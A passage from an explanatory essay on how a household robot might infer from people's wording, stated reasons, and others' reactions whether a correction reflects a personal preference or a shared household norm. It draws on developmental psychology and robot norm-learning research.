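The most common generic form was the impersonal "se", which has no exact English equivalent. "Se trabaja de lunes a viernes" means roughly that people work from Monday to Friday. The researchers repeated the task with unfamiliar objects to see how listeners interpret such forms. Each of 303 participants compared a speaker who used "I" with one who used "se", the formal "you" (*usted*) or the informal "you" (*tú*).

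| Form compared with "I" | How often participants chose it as correct | Participants who thought it meant only them | How often the rest chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Se" | 78% | None | 78% |
| Formal "you" | 61% | 20% | 68% |
| Informal "you" | 55% (not significantly above chance) | 38% | 67% |

Participants who thought "you" meant only them chose the version given by the speaker who said "you" just 37.5% of the time, so for them "I" was more persuasive. "You" signals a norm only when the listener recognises that the speaker means people in general, and "se" makes that meaning unambiguous. In this task, the questions and statements that used *tú* and *usted* all stated the pronoun explicitly, which may have encouraged participants to read it as meaning only them.

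A Spanish-speaking Ana could use this form to object by saying "Eso no se hace", roughly "that isn't done". In English, she might have to rely on stress. Salvador and colleagues point out that "How do *you* cook a turkey?", with "you" stressed, asks about one person's method. A robot that works from a written transcript misses that cue.

### "Always" and "today"

In the tea-party experiment, young children gave way somewhat more often to a norm than to one person's preference, but the wording of the two differed in several cues at once. The speaker expressed the norm as "For tea parties at Duke, we always use this kind of snack" and the preference as "For my tea party today, I feel like using this snack".

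The two sentences differ in four ways. One names a group, uses "we" and "always", and concerns a kind of snack. The other names a single person's party, uses "I" and "today", and concerns a particular snack. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which of these differences produced the result. A robot's designers could use the result to justify giving weight to all four features together, but not to "always" alone.

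"We" indicates who a correction applies to (its social scope), and "always" indicates when it applies (its situational scope). If Ana says "I always keep my plate until coffee", she is describing a lasting preference about her own plate, not Ben's. If she says "We're leaving the plates tonight", she may mean the whole household, but only for one dinner. A robot that took "always" as a sign of a norm would wrongly apply Ana's habits to everyone.

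Even "we always" literally describes only what people do. A family may always have pizza on Fridays without anyone thinking they ought to. But adults often infer what people should do from what they do. Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) found that learning how others behave changed people's views of what is right. The change was larger for fairness and conventional behaviour than for preferences or acts that harm someone. Waiting to clear plates is conventional behaviour, so "we always wait" is more likely to suggest an obligation than "we always have pizza".

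The timing matters too. If Ana told a friend that her family always waits, she could be describing a habit. When she says it to stop the robot's hand, she is giving her family's practice as a reason for the robot to wait. The robot can reasonably take this as a demand, even though the sentence contains no "should".

Someone can also state both parts of a norm outright. Malle and colleagues point out that an instruction can convey how common a behaviour is, as in "Everybody here is making a donation", and that its wording can show how strongly the community demands it. Ana could say, "Everyone here waits, and they'd be annoyed if you didn't." But Malle and colleagues think people seldom give such explicit instructions, so the robot will usually have less information than this.

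### When the wording misleads

People have a reason to present their tastes as rules. Göckeritz and colleagues describe normative language as a powerful way to pressure others to conform, and the pronoun experiments suggest that even a small wording change can make a behaviour seem more correct. Ana might say "One doesn't clear plates early" when she means that she hates being rushed. She may sincerely believe it is a rule, because people can overestimate how many others agree with them.

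Newcomers may be especially likely to hear invented rules presented as settled. Göckeritz and colleagues describe an earlier study by Nobes in which children aged five to seven invented rules for building a bridge and announced them as if they were beyond discussion. These announcements doubled when experienced children played with newcomers. A newcomer who hears such a rule can't tell whether the others ever agreed to it, and neither can a robot new to a household.

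Agreement can still affect what people pass on. In the marble study, one girl suggested waiting until four marbles were in the bucket before emptying it, but the other children in her group refused. She did not teach the rule to the newcomers she later played with. A group of boys accepted one member's rule that marbles that missed the bucket must go back to the start, even though this put their winnings at risk. All of them taught the rule to newcomers in normative language. Two groups can't show how often this happens, but they suggest that people don't present every wish as a rule.

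People also have reasons to make rules sound like preferences. Of the participants who read that people "should" donate all their tokens, 31% felt that someone was trying to force them. Ana may want to avoid giving that impression, especially with other people listening. If the guest has just started stacking plates, telling the robot "It's rude to clear early" would embarrass the guest, so she might say "I'd rather you left that for now" instead. A robot that took her literally would record a household rule as Ana's personal preference.

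Appealing to other people's opinions does not remove the uncertainty either. "Most people think one should" nearly matches the definition of a normative expectation, yet Kuang and Bicchieri found that participants considered messages of this type vague or uninformative more often than direct injunctions (19.6% versus 6.9%). Some wanted to know how many people thought so, who they were and whether they acted accordingly. The robot would lack the same information if Ana said, "People don't like that."

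Most of this research also involves speech quite different from a rebuke to a robot, since the speakers usually described what they did with an object or how they behaved in a certain place. In her second experiment, Orvell asked participants to imagine that they had first asked, "What do you do with this?" so that "you" would sound general. A robot reaching for a plate has not asked a question, so if Ana says "You don't clear plates during dinner", she may mean that nobody should, or she may be telling the robot what its job is.

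A rule about the robot's job can still be a household norm if Ana and Ben both expect the robot to follow it. But it binds only the robot, so Ben could stack the plates himself without breaking it. The experiments also don't show whether people choose their pronouns for a robot as they do for another person. Some people might explain a rule more fully to a robot because they think it knows nothing about manners, and others might only give it short commands.

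### Five versions of Ana's correction

With these limits in mind, the robot could draw different conclusions from five things Ana might say as it reaches for her plate.

| What Ana says | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't do that." | No particular reading | Whose plates she minds about, and who agrees with her |
| "I don't like it when you take my plate." | A personal preference | Whether she is politely softening a rule |
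| "It's rude to clear plates while people are eating." | A personal normative belief or a social norm | Whether Ben or the guest would be offended |
| "You don't clear plates while people are eating." | A rule that goes beyond Ana's own plate, and probably a social norm | Whether "you" means everyone or just the robot, and which group has the rule |
| "We always leave the plates until everyone has finished." | A social norm of the household | Whether Ben would say the same, and whether it is only a habit |

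The nouns matter as much as the pronouns. "My plate" limits the objection to Ana's own plate, while "plates" extends it to Ben's and the guest's. After any of the last three versions, the robot has good reason to leave Ben's plate alone while someone is still eating and Ana is at the table. It should be less sure whether to do the same on an evening when she is out, because she may have been stating only her own conviction. "We always" is the strongest evidence that Ben shares it, since it includes a claim about him that Ana is well placed to make, though she could be wrong.

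The robot can also learn how Ana usually talks. If she says "we always" about the plates, the thermostat and her favourite radio station, and Ben keeps changing the station, the robot should treat the phrase as weaker evidence of a shared norm the next time she uses it. "We" should count as stronger evidence if she normally says "I" and switches only for the plates.

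## What the stated reason shows

People who object often say why. Ana might tell the robot to leave her plate because the guest is still eating, because the household always waits, because the clatter annoys her, or because the plate is hers. Each reason makes her objection depend on something different, such as the guest's comfort or her own permission. Once the robot knows what that is, it can work out when the objection would stop applying, and often whether it also covers Ben's plate.

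### Moral, conventional and personal matters

Developmental psychologists have studied such reasons since the 1970s using social domain theory, which Elliot Turiel, Larry Nucci and Judith Smetana developed. *Origins and Development of Morality* (Killen and Smetana, 2015) describes its three domains. Moral matters concern welfare, fairness and rights. Conventional matters concern the customs and traditions a group uses to run itself. Personal matters are those a person is entitled to decide alone, such as whether to drink tea or coffee.

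Turiel separated moral from conventional matters with two questions from moral philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*. Would the act be wrong in another place or at another time? Would it still be wrong if the person in charge said there was no rule against it? BOLD's *Young children don't blindly adopt adult norms* reports that preschoolers usually say hitting would stay wrong whatever the teacher decided, but a school could drop its uniform. Most children in these studies drew such distinctions by their fourth birthday. When researchers asked why an act was wrong, children tended to mention harm for moral matters, and custom, authority or punishment for conventional ones.

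For a personal matter, the question is instead whether it is anyone else's business. If Ana only likes having a plate in front of her, that is not for Ben to approve or forbid.

The domains do not exactly match the three readings of Ana's words. A conventional reason fits a household norm well, and a personal reason fits a preference. A moral reason fits either a personal normative belief or a rule that the household shares, because one person can think an act is harmful when nobody else does. Bicchieri would classify a shared moral rule separately from social norms.

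People can also opt out of many conventions. In *Young children think you can opt out of social-conventional but not moral practices*, Josephs and Rakoczy (2016) tested whether 48 three-year-olds understood this. Half of them saw a puppet tear up paper it was supposed to fold in a game, and half saw it tear up a picture that an adult had painted. Sometimes the puppet had first said that it didn't want to take part and would rather make snippets.

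Over two trials, children protested against the wrong move in the game an average of 0.92 times when the puppet had said it would play, and 0.55 times when it had opted out. For the torn picture, the averages were 0.71 and 0.54, a difference that was not statistically significant. Protest fell in both cases, so the contrast between them is modest. But some children objected as soon as the puppet announced its plan for the picture, while hardly any objected when it announced that it was leaving the game.

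The same test could apply to dinner. If Ana and Ben decide to eat in front of the television and skip the usual manners, an objection based on custom should no longer hold, but an objection that the robot is making a slow eater feel hurried still should.

### The reasons parents give

Parents correct toddlers often enough for researchers to count the reasons they give. For *Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions*, Dahl (2016) filmed 26 American families at home when a child was about 14, 19 and 24 months old. During 72 visits of two and a half hours each, mothers stepped in 1,861 times, or about ten times an hour.

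Only 6% of these situations involved harm to someone else, such as hitting or biting. Another 38% were prudential, meaning the child was endangering himself or herself, and 56% were pragmatic, meaning the child was making a mess or causing inconvenience. Breaches of convention were so rare that Dahl left them out. Mothers gave a reason in 41% of situations. The table shows how often they used some of the main kinds of reason, as a share of the situations in which they gave one.

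| Reason | Example | Harm to others | Danger to the child | Mess or inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to another person | "That'll hurt your sister" | 63% | 0% | 1% |
| Harm to the child | "You'll hurt yourself" | 0% | 44% | 1% |
| Disorder or damage | "Look at this mess" | 0% | 4% | 25% |
| A general rule | "We don't run in the stairs" | 11% | 17% | 11% |
| Someone's feelings or wishes | "That's annoying me" | 0% | 5% | 7% |
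| Ownership | "That's mommy's cup" | 2% | 1% | 5% |

When a mother mentioned harm to another person, she was almost certainly reacting to harm. A general rule was much less informative, because mothers stated one about equally often for all three kinds of transgression. So if Ana says "We don't do that", the robot can't tell whether the rule protects the guest, the tablecloth or a family custom.

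Many of these objections were about practical matters. Ana may simply fear that the robot will drip gravy on the tablecloth, which is neither a preference for keeping her plate nor a norm about waiting. Because robots are clumsy, they may hear this kind of objection often, and a robot that considers only preferences and norms will misclassify it.

Even trained observers often had to ask a mother why she had objected. After each visit, they reviewed the video and telephoned her about the situations in which her motive was unclear, typically 30% to 40% of the total. They knew the family setting and had watched the whole scene, so a robot will probably be unsure at least as often.

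Mothers also let pragmatic transgressions go more readily than moral ones. Dahl's (2014) dissertation, *Mothers’ Orientations to Infants’ Moral, Prudential, and Pragmatic Transgressions*, cites an earlier study in which mothers responded to 85% of moral transgressions but only 46% of pragmatic ones. In the home observations, mothers gave in or compromised in 2.5% of situations involving harm to others and 10.3% of those involving mess or inconvenience.

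Personal matters leave the most room for bargaining. For *Social Interactions in the Home and the Development of Young Children's Conceptions of the Personal*, Nucci and Weber (1995) observed and interviewed 20 middle-class children aged three and four and their mothers. The mothers tended to give direct messages about moral, conventional and prudential matters, but on personal matters they negotiated more and were more likely to offer a choice. The mothers also said that young children need such freedom to develop a sense of autonomy. So if Ana answers "Oh, take it if it's in your way", she was probably not defending a moral rule.

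A missing reason may also be a slight clue. Killen and Smetana report a study in which mothers of six- to ten-year-olds explained why moral transgressions were wrong but tended to respond to conventional ones with yelling or threats. The plate rule is a convention, so Ana may be less inclined to explain it than she would be if the robot had hurt someone. These findings are all about mothers and children, though.

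### From Ana's reason to Ben's plate

Suppose Ben has finished, the guest is still eating, and Ana has just given the robot one of five reasons for leaving her plate.

| Ana's reason | What would lift the objection | What to do with Ben's plate |
|---|---|---|
| "You'll make our guest feel rushed." | The guest finishes, or really doesn't mind | Leave it |
| "That's not how we do it here." | The household changes its custom | Leave it |
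| "I find the clatter annoying." | The robot clears quietly, or Ana leaves the room | Clear it quietly, or wait |
| "That one's mine." | Ana gives permission | Find out what Ben wants |
| "You'll get gravy on the cloth." | The robot can carry the plate without spilling | Clear it carefully |

The first reason includes the claim that the guest feels rushed, which the robot can check without knowing whether Ben agrees with Ana. If the claim is true, it is a reason to wait even if nobody in the household has thought about it. But Ana may still be the only one who thinks a guest's comfort matters more than a tidy table.

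The robot needs Ben to check the claim "That's not how we do it here." Watching the guest won't help, because a custom can persist even if breaking it would bother no guest.

"I find the clatter annoying" is a personal reason, but it applies to Ben's plate as well as Ana's, because his clatters just as much. The robot would be wrong to conclude that a reason about one person's feelings concerns only that person's things. It would be equally wrong to keep quiet on evenings when Ana is out, unless somebody else minds the noise.

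### "It's mine"

Ownership combines a preference with a norm. If Ana says "Leave that mug, it's mine", what others may do with the mug depends on what she wants. She can lend it to the guest, let the robot wash it or keep everyone away from it. But others are obliged to respect her wish because of a shared rule that people should not take each other's things without permission.

Judged by Turiel's questions, the rule looks moral in two respects. Taking people's things without permission is wrong in other homes too, and it would still be wrong if Ben announced that the rule no longer applied to Ana's mug. Social domain researchers have long used stealing and destroying property as clear moral examples. Yet Ana can lift the prohibition on her own mug whenever she likes. In the experiment with the torn picture, the puppet could not excuse itself by opting out, but the adult who had painted the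 picture could presumably have given it permission.

The robot should therefore store Ana's wish about the mug in her profile and the rule about asking with the household's norms. If it stores only the wish, it will leave Ana's mug alone but throw away Ben's. If it turns the wish into a norm, it will refuse to touch anyone's mug, even when the owner asks it to.

A plate at dinner is a weaker case, because it probably belongs to the household and is Ana's only while she is using it. But the same reasoning applies during the meal. If Ana says the plate is hers, Ben presumably has the same say over his, so the robot should look for a sign of what Ben wants rather than clear his plate automatically or leave it because of what Ana said.

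Wishes about one's body, personal space and privacy work the same way. Ana may dislike it when the robot touches her shoulder or stands close behind her, while Ben doesn't mind. The wish is hers alone, but everyone has a duty to respect it, and Ben could object on her behalf without sharing her dislike. Killen and Smetana describe adolescents as thinking about religion in a similar way, partly as a personal choice and partly as a freedom that morality should protect.

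Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot Interaction in Embodied Intelligence Demands a Shift From Static Privacy Controls*, consider a robot that comments on a personal conversation and is told "That's private". They propose that the robot treat such a correction as a strong signal about what it did in that situation and build a model of each user's boundaries. But if Ana gives this correction, the robot should also learn that Ben may have boundaries of his own, and be careful with his conversations before he complains.

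People can agree that they should respect each other's wishes and still disagree about which matters are personal. Zhang and colleagues mention a parent who wants the robot to monitor a room and a teenager who wants privacy there. In research that Killen and Smetana review, 13- and 15-year-olds were more likely than their parents to support requests such as keeping a diary private. A robot that hears "That's my business" has learned that the speaker claims the matter is personal, which others in the household may dispute.

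Mothers do not always uphold a child's claim of ownership. Killen and Smetana cite observations by Hildy Ross, who found that mothers settling quarrels over toys did not consistently support the owner over the child who had the toy, because they cared more about restoring harmony. A mother may also appeal to ownership because of a different concern. If she says "That's mommy's cup," she may be worried that the coffee in it is hot. Smetana, Kochanska and Chuang followed mothers of toddlers from 14 to 24 months and found that they justified rules about property on prudential grounds, as they did rules about safety.

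### A robot that learns who owns what

*That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019) presents a system that separates the parts of a correction. In its hypothetical example, a cleaning robot reaches for a mug and hears "Don't, that's Casey's!" The speaker has told the robot that the mug belongs to Casey (an ownership claim), that it should not pick up this mug (an object-specific permission), and that Casey's ownership is the reason (a norm).

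The system stores ownership, permissions and general rules separately. It records the probability that each person owns each object, and an object's probabilities can add up to more than one because people can own things jointly. It lists the actions that people have allowed or forbidden on particular objects, and it keeps general rules, such as one against throwing away anything that has an owner. If a wallet has a 75% probability of belonging to someone, the rule has the same probability of applying to it, and the system follows the rule if that probability is above a threshold the user sets.

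People can state a rule outright or let the robot work one out from examples. To learn from a prohibition, the robot starts with a rule that forbids the action on every object. It then adds conditions, such as an owner, a colour or a location, so that the rule still covers the forbidden object but excludes most objects that people have allowed. When somebody permits an action that a rule forbids, the robot narrows the rule.

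Tan and colleagues assume that people who state a rule to the robot leave out details but don't understate how broadly it applies. "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean "while I'm using it", but it almost never means "Don't touch people's stuff!", even if that is also a norm the robot should learn. So the robot may narrow a stated rule but doesn't widen it. It can learn the broader norm from examples involving several owners or from someone stating it.

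The robot can also use an objection to infer who owns an object. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gives a mug a 30% chance of being Casey's and a 70% chance of having no owner. It knows that it must not throw away anything that is owned or red, and in poor light it gives the mug a 20% chance of being red. Then someone stops it from throwing the mug away.

If the mug is Casey's, the rules forbid throwing it away. If not, they forbid it only if the mug is red. The overall probability of a prohibition was therefore 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.44. Dividing 0.3 by 0.44 gives a new probability of about 68% that the mug is Casey's. Without the rule about red things, the robot would have been certain that the mug was Casey's, because ownership would have been the only explanation.

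An objection might instead mean that the robot is missing a rule. The researchers write that the robot would ideally weigh possible rules and possible owners together, but they had no principled way to say how probable each rule was beforehand, so they used a shortcut. If more than 10% of the permissions that people have given conflict with the robot's rules, the robot looks for new rules. Otherwise it keeps its rules and revises its beliefs about who owns what.

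The system was tested in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks and three people, who each owned five. One rule forbade the robot to put anyone's blocks in the bin, another to pick up one particular person's blocks, and a third to collect red blocks. The robot therefore had to learn both a general ownership norm and a restriction that applied to only one owner.

When the robot knew the owners and had permissions for half the blocks, its rules predicted what it was allowed to do with an average accuracy of 94.5%. With permissions for a quarter of the blocks and uncertain ownership, accuracy fell to 76.1%, compared with 58.3% for assuming that everything was allowed. In that case, the learned rules often meant something quite different from the real ones. A robot can therefore behave acceptably most of the time while misunderstanding whom a rule protects.

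In another test, the robot had to throw away some of 20 blocks and leave the rest, and someone corrected it after each mistake. It made 6.3 mistakes on average, whereas a robot that assumed everything was allowed would have made 15.

The researchers also ran the system on a real robot, Baxter. When one of them said "No Baxter, that's mine!", the robot put the object back and avoided other objects it correctly guessed were his. It later refused a second person's request to throw away something it thought belonged to the first. But when the second person claimed to be the sole owner, the robot accepted the claim and threw the object away.

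The system's trust in what people say is a serious limit. It can't represent a prohibition that only one person endorses, because a stored permission records the action and the object but not who else agrees. It learns only norms about its own actions and can't handle borrowing. To represent the plate rule, it would also need a new condition for whether anyone is still eating.

### Missing reasons and excuses

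Social domain theory ties moral judgments to harm, justice and rights, but critics have argued that many people moralise acts that hurt nobody. The anthropologist Richard Shweder and two colleagues asked Hindus in Bhubaneswar, India, about a son who gets a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father's death. The Hindu participants considered this a serious transgression, while Americans saw nothing wrong with it. The Hindus' answers fitted a moral rule, although an outsider would see no victim.

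Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied that the two groups disagreed about the facts. The Hindu participants believed that the son's meal would keep his father's soul from salvation, so in their view it did great harm. This reply suggests that a robot should not judge a reason by its own beliefs about what is harmful, because Ana may be objecting to a danger or an insult that the robot doesn't know about.

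Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias then wrote stories with no obvious victim, such as one about a family that eats its own dog after a car kills it, and asked participants whether anyone was hurt. People in Recife, a poorer Brazilian city, were more likely to treat such acts as moral transgressions than people in Philadelphia. Social class had a larger effect than location, and poorer participants moralised more in all the cities studied. A robot that classed a correction as a preference whenever nobody was hurt would therefore make more mistakes in some households than in others.

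*Representations of moral violations* suggests both sides are partly right. People may broadly agree on the features of a moral violation, such as being harmful and wrong everywhere, but still differ on which acts count as violations. If so, the robot can use the domain theorists' questions with many families but shouldn't assume it already knows the answers.

The questions don't clearly classify manners as moral or conventional. The encyclopedia cites a study in which American college students judged a breach of etiquette to be wrong even if an authority permitted it, which fits the moral pattern, but not wrong everywhere, which fits the conventional one. So if Ana insists that clearing early would be rude even if Ben said it was fine, she may still be defending a local custom.

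Haidt has also argued that moral reactions are mostly quick intuitions and that people find their reasons afterwards. Killen and Smetana answer that the evidence comes largely from bizarre cases such as incest and eating one's dog, and that the theory doesn't explain why people agonise over hard decisions. They add that an adult's reaction may look automatic because she worked it out as a child and it has since become a habit.

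That answer may well be right about where moral judgments come from, but it doesn't help the robot much at dinner, because Ana can't state her reason whether she has forgotten it or never had one. If she says "I don't know, you just don't", the robot shouldn't classify the rule as a preference just because she gives no reason, since someone who simply likes to keep her plate can usually say so.

People who do give a reason may be making an excuse. Ana may say the guest needs more time when she wants to linger over her own plate. Social domain researchers partly guard against this by also asking whether the act would be wrong elsewhere or with permission. The robot can compare Ana's reason with what she does later. If she says the clatter disturbs the guest but objects just as much when the robot clears silently, the noise was at most part of her reason.

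A robot can still learn about the household from an excuse. Ana would probably choose a reason she expects Ben and the guest to accept, so an appeal to the guest's comfort suggests that people at her table think guests should not feel hurried, even if that was not what bothered her.

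## What other people's reactions show

The robot can learn what Ana thinks, and what she believes about Ben, from her words and reasons. But it needs to watch Ben to find out whether she is right about him.

Ben's reaction can help the robot judge whether Ana's normative expectation, her belief that Ben thinks the plates ought to stay, is correct. If Ben objects unprompted, although the plate isn't his, that is direct evidence that she is right. If he only backs Ana up after she has spoken, which is third-party endorsement, he may be giving his own view or going along with hers. If he says nothing, the robot can infer little until it knows how readily he speaks up.

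### Objections from people the act does not affect

Suppose the robot reaches for Ana's plate and Ben says "Leave that" before she can. He loses nothing if the robot takes her plate, so wanting to keep his own doesn't explain his objection. He more likely thinks the robot ought not to clear hers. Rakoczy and Schmidt explain in *The Early Ontogeny of Social Norms* that a norm applies to anyone in the same circumstances, so people who understand a norm will enforce it on others as well as follow it themselves.

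Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, tested whether young children do this. An adult showed 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds two ways to get a block into a gutter at the end of a board: pushing it with a wooden bat or tilting the board. In half of the tasks, the adult gave the correct action an invented name, such as "daxing", and treated the second as a mistake. In the rest, the adult presented both as things one could do. A puppet called Max then announced either that he would dax or that he would show the child something, and performed the second action.

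Both age groups protested more when Max's action was a mistake than when it wasn't. A child who merely preferred the bat should have protested equally in both cases. Only the three-year-olds used significantly more normative language, such as "It does not go like this!", when the action was a mistake.

In a second experiment, even the lesson was the same in both cases. Three-year-olds learned a game with building blocks, and Max then used the blocks for ordinary building. The children protested significantly more if he had said he would play the game than if he had said he would rather build.

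The robot could make a similar comparison. If Ben stops it from taking Ana's plate while the guest is eating but lets it take her plate when she has eaten alone, he probably doesn't just like seeing a plate there.

Adults will even pay to enforce a norm. In 2004, the economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher published an experiment that added an observer to the dictator game. The dictator had 100 points, worth real money, and could give as many as 50 to a recipient who had none. The observer had 50 points and could spend them to punish the dictator, who lost three points for each one spent. Everyone was anonymous and played once, so observers had nothing to gain by punishing.

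Of the 22 observers, roughly 60% punished at each level of giving below an equal split. When the dictator gave nothing, observers spent 14 points on average, which cut the dictator's 100 points to 58. Recipients predicted this fairly accurately, expecting slightly but not significantly harsher punishment. Their predictions resemble Bicchieri's stronger kind of normative expectation, in which people believe that others may punish a breach.

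Even these observers had something at stake. A dictator who kept more than half ended up richer than the observer, and some economic theories attribute the punishment to people's dislike of such inequality. Ben may have a hidden stake too. If he likes to linger over dinner, he may defend Ana's plate because the robot could take his next. His objection would be better evidence of a norm if it went against his interests, for instance if he wanted the table clear for a card game and still told the robot to wait.

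An objection from someone unaffected helps rule out a personal preference, but Ben might still be expressing a private conviction. The robot has good evidence of a household norm only when both of them object and neither is just following the other.

### Insiders and outsiders

Whether people enforce a rule can also depend on who breaks it. *Young children enforce social norms selectively depending on the violator's group affiliation* (Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2012) describes an experiment in which 64 three-year-olds joined a group called the Daxos and received a matching bracelet. In four tasks, each child then watched a puppet that was either a fellow Daxo or a "Fendi" from far away, with a different bracelet and a French accent. Some children saw the puppet play games differently from the way an adult had just played them. Others saw it destroy things the adult had made, such as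 a balloon with a flower drawn on it. The adult had turned away, so it was up to the child to object.

| What the puppet did | Average protests out of four, own group | Average protests out of four, other group |
|---|---|---|
| Played a game differently | 1.81 | 0.56 |
| Destroyed the adult's work | 1.81 | 1.75 |

The children held only their own group to the rules of the game, but they objected to destruction by anyone. The adult had introduced each action with "We do it like this!", which might have seemed to exclude the outsider. Schmidt and colleagues therefore repeated the game tasks without that phrase or the accent, and the difference remained, with 2.06 protests for the children's own group and 0.75 for the outsider.

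Membership may matter because a convention rests on agreement. In *Young Children Understand the Role of Agreement in Establishing Arbitrary Norms* (Schmidt, Rakoczy and colleagues, 2016), 96 three-year-olds had the chance to agree on arbitrary rules with puppets. The children enforced a rule only on a puppet that had agreed to it, not on one that had dissented or didn't know about it.

Ben's silence when the guest stacks plates early is weak evidence against a household rule, because he may not expect a guest to know or follow it. If he stops the guest from throwing away Ana's letters, he is probably enforcing a norm he thinks applies to everyone.

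How Ben sees the robot is less clear. He might see it as part of the household and hold it to every local custom, or as an appliance that can't be expected to know better. The robot could find out by noticing whether he ever corrects its manners. If he corrects only breakages and spills, his silence about the plates is weaker evidence.

### The dispute over what protest proves

Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, argue that protest alone doesn't show that a child understands norms. In the daxing game, an adult introduces the rule, so the child may be objecting because Max, the puppet, has disobeyed her. Max also says he will dax and then does something else, so the child may be reacting to the mismatch. Or the child may think Max can't manage the right action and be trying to help. In one study they cite, children used as much normative language when a puppet's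 hands were tied together, so that it couldn't follow the rules, as when it was free to follow them.

To study the effect of a mismatch between what someone says they will do and what they do, Brandl and colleagues acted out scenes with toy figures for 37 children aged three to five. In one scene, a figure said it would cross the road and then crossed at a red light. Five children commented, one of them in normative terms. In another, the figure said it would cross the road but walked across a yard instead, even though the light was green. Fifteen children commented, six of them in normative terms such as "Wrong!", although the figure had broken no traffic rule.

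Children may intervene less when they are watching a story, but when the researchers acted out the daxing game in miniature, 15 of 32 children protested in normative language. The researchers estimated roughly the same rate for the original experiment.

The critics use Bicchieri's distinction to argue that a child who says "This is wrong" may only be annoyed that an empirical expectation failed, and may not believe that people expect each other to follow the rule.

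Rakoczy, Schmidt and their colleagues have evidence against several of these explanations, some of it older than the critique. If children protested to help members of their own group, they should also have helped those members more with practical tasks, such as working a music box, but they corrected both groups about equally on such tasks. More than two-thirds of the children who protested against a fellow Daxo's play also voiced clear disapproval, which is hard to interpret as help. The puppets in that experiment never promised to play the game, so they didn't contradict themselves.

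In the trash-bag experiment, three-year-olds protested after watching an adult do something pointless with a piece of junk. Disobedience is a poor explanation for their protests. In the version with the fewest cues, the adult was a stranger at another table who never spoke to the child, so there was no instruction to disobey. Tomasello (2025), in *Children's developing understanding of social norms*, writes that by about five, children make up their own game rules and treat them as binding on everyone involved. He takes this to suggest that they think norms bind people through agreement as well as through adult authority.

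It is harder to rule out that the children protested because a prediction failed. Children who merely predicted that all Daxos would play the same way would be surprised by a Daxo who didn't, but not by a Fendi who didn't. The difference between the groups fits both this explanation and a normative one. The critics do accept that protest is some evidence of normative understanding, though not conclusive, and a robot that works with probabilities can use such evidence.

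Ben is an adult and certainly understands norms, but the critics' alternative explanations could still apply when he objects. If Ana told the robot last week to leave the plates, he may object because it is ignoring her. If the robot has just announced that it will wait for everyone to finish, he may object because it didn't do what it said. He may also think it is malfunctioning and try to fix it. His objection is better evidence of a norm when the robot has received no order about plates and announced no plan.

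### Rules inferred from too little

People can also enforce a rule that nobody else has. Schmidt and colleagues first ran their experiment with objects that an adult took from her own bag. Children protested an average of 1.13 times out of four after seeing her use the objects deliberately, and 0.38 times after an apparent accident. When she demonstrated the action for the child's benefit, the average was 1.56, not significantly more than when the child happened to see it. So a single deliberate act could be enough to lead children to protest, even without teaching.

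The researchers don't think children turn everything they see into a rule. The actions in the experiment were arbitrary and had no obvious practical purpose, which may have made them look like a custom. Leaving a dirty plate in front of someone could look much the same to a visitor who doesn't know the reason.

A pattern across a group can have a similar effect. Steven Roberts, Susan Gelman and Arnold Ho told children aged four to thirteen that members of an invented group usually listened to a certain kind of music. The children then disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and some explained that it wasn't allowed. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* reviews this study and related evidence from adults. In a survey of 30 European countries, adults who thought a questionable behaviour, such as paying cash to avoid tax, was more common tended to find it easier to justify. That correlation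 doesn't show which belief came first, since people may also assume that others do what they find acceptable themselves.

At dinner, a guest who has seen the plates stay on the table three times may tell the robot, "They wait until everyone's done here." The guest has probably described the household's behaviour correctly. But Ana and Ben may have just been too busy talking to clear up, and the guest may have mistaken what they did for a rule about what people should do.

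The robot can lead people to make the same inference. Suppose it mistakes Ana's preference for a household norm and leaves everyone's plate for a month. Ben may come to feel that plates ought to stay and object when the robot finally takes one early. His objection would seem to confirm the robot's original guess, even though the robot's own behaviour caused the objection. By then the household might have a real norm, but one that nobody wanted when the robot arrived.

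### Silence

If the household has a norm, Ben has a reason to object when the robot takes Ana's plate. His silence is some evidence against a norm, but only to the extent that he would have spoken up if there were one. In the traffic-light scenes, almost all the children answered questions about the rule correctly, but 32 of the 37 made no comment when the figure crossed on red. When a puppet destroyed an adult's work, 5 of the 16 children in each group never protested.

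Whether someone protests depends partly on temperament. Rakoczy and colleagues gave children practice tasks in which Max made simple practical mistakes, such as forgetting a tool he needed. Children who corrected him more often in these tasks also protested more in the games, with a correlation of 0.46. The researchers suggest that some quiet children noticed the mistakes but were too shy to interfere. The robot can likewise consider how often Ben corrects it. If he regularly tells it that the mugs are on the wrong shelf, his silence about the plate is more informative than silence from someone who never corrects it.

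Communities also differ in how willing people are to punish. In *Fairness Without Punishment*, Henrich and Henrich ran experiments on dividing money and found people in two Fijian villages much less willing to punish than American university students. In one game, a player could reject a proposed split and leave both sides with nothing. Most villagers accepted an offer of zero, even though rejecting it to punish the proposer would have cost them no money. A robot whose designers tuned it to outspoken families would read too much approval into a reserved family's silence.

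People also look to each other before they object. When Brandl and colleagues repeated the daxing experiment, many children first looked at the adult and intervened only after she ignored them. Children may reason that if she doesn't object, Max must be following the rules. At dinner, Ben may leave the matter to Ana because it is her plate, and the guest may leave it to the hosts. The robot shouldn't count three silent people as three separate votes for clearing the plate.

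Once Ana has objected, the robot should barely change its estimate if Ben stays silent, because he would probably keep quiet whether or not he agreed with her. He may agree and see no need to repeat her, since the robot has already stopped, or he may disagree but not want to contradict her in front of a guest.

People can also show disapproval later in other ways. After a fellow Daxo destroyed the adult's work, each child chose whether that puppet or the outsider should have a toy. The children who chose the outsider had protested 1.11 times on average, compared with 2.71 for those who chose the Daxo. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that children may have avoided the puppet instead of protesting, though there were only 16 children. Similarly, Ben might say nothing tonight but keep his plate out of the robot's reach tomorrow.

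### When agreement adds little

Suppose Ana tells the robot "Don't do that" and Ben adds "Yes, leave it." How much the robot learns from Ben depends on how likely he would have been to say this if the household had no norm.

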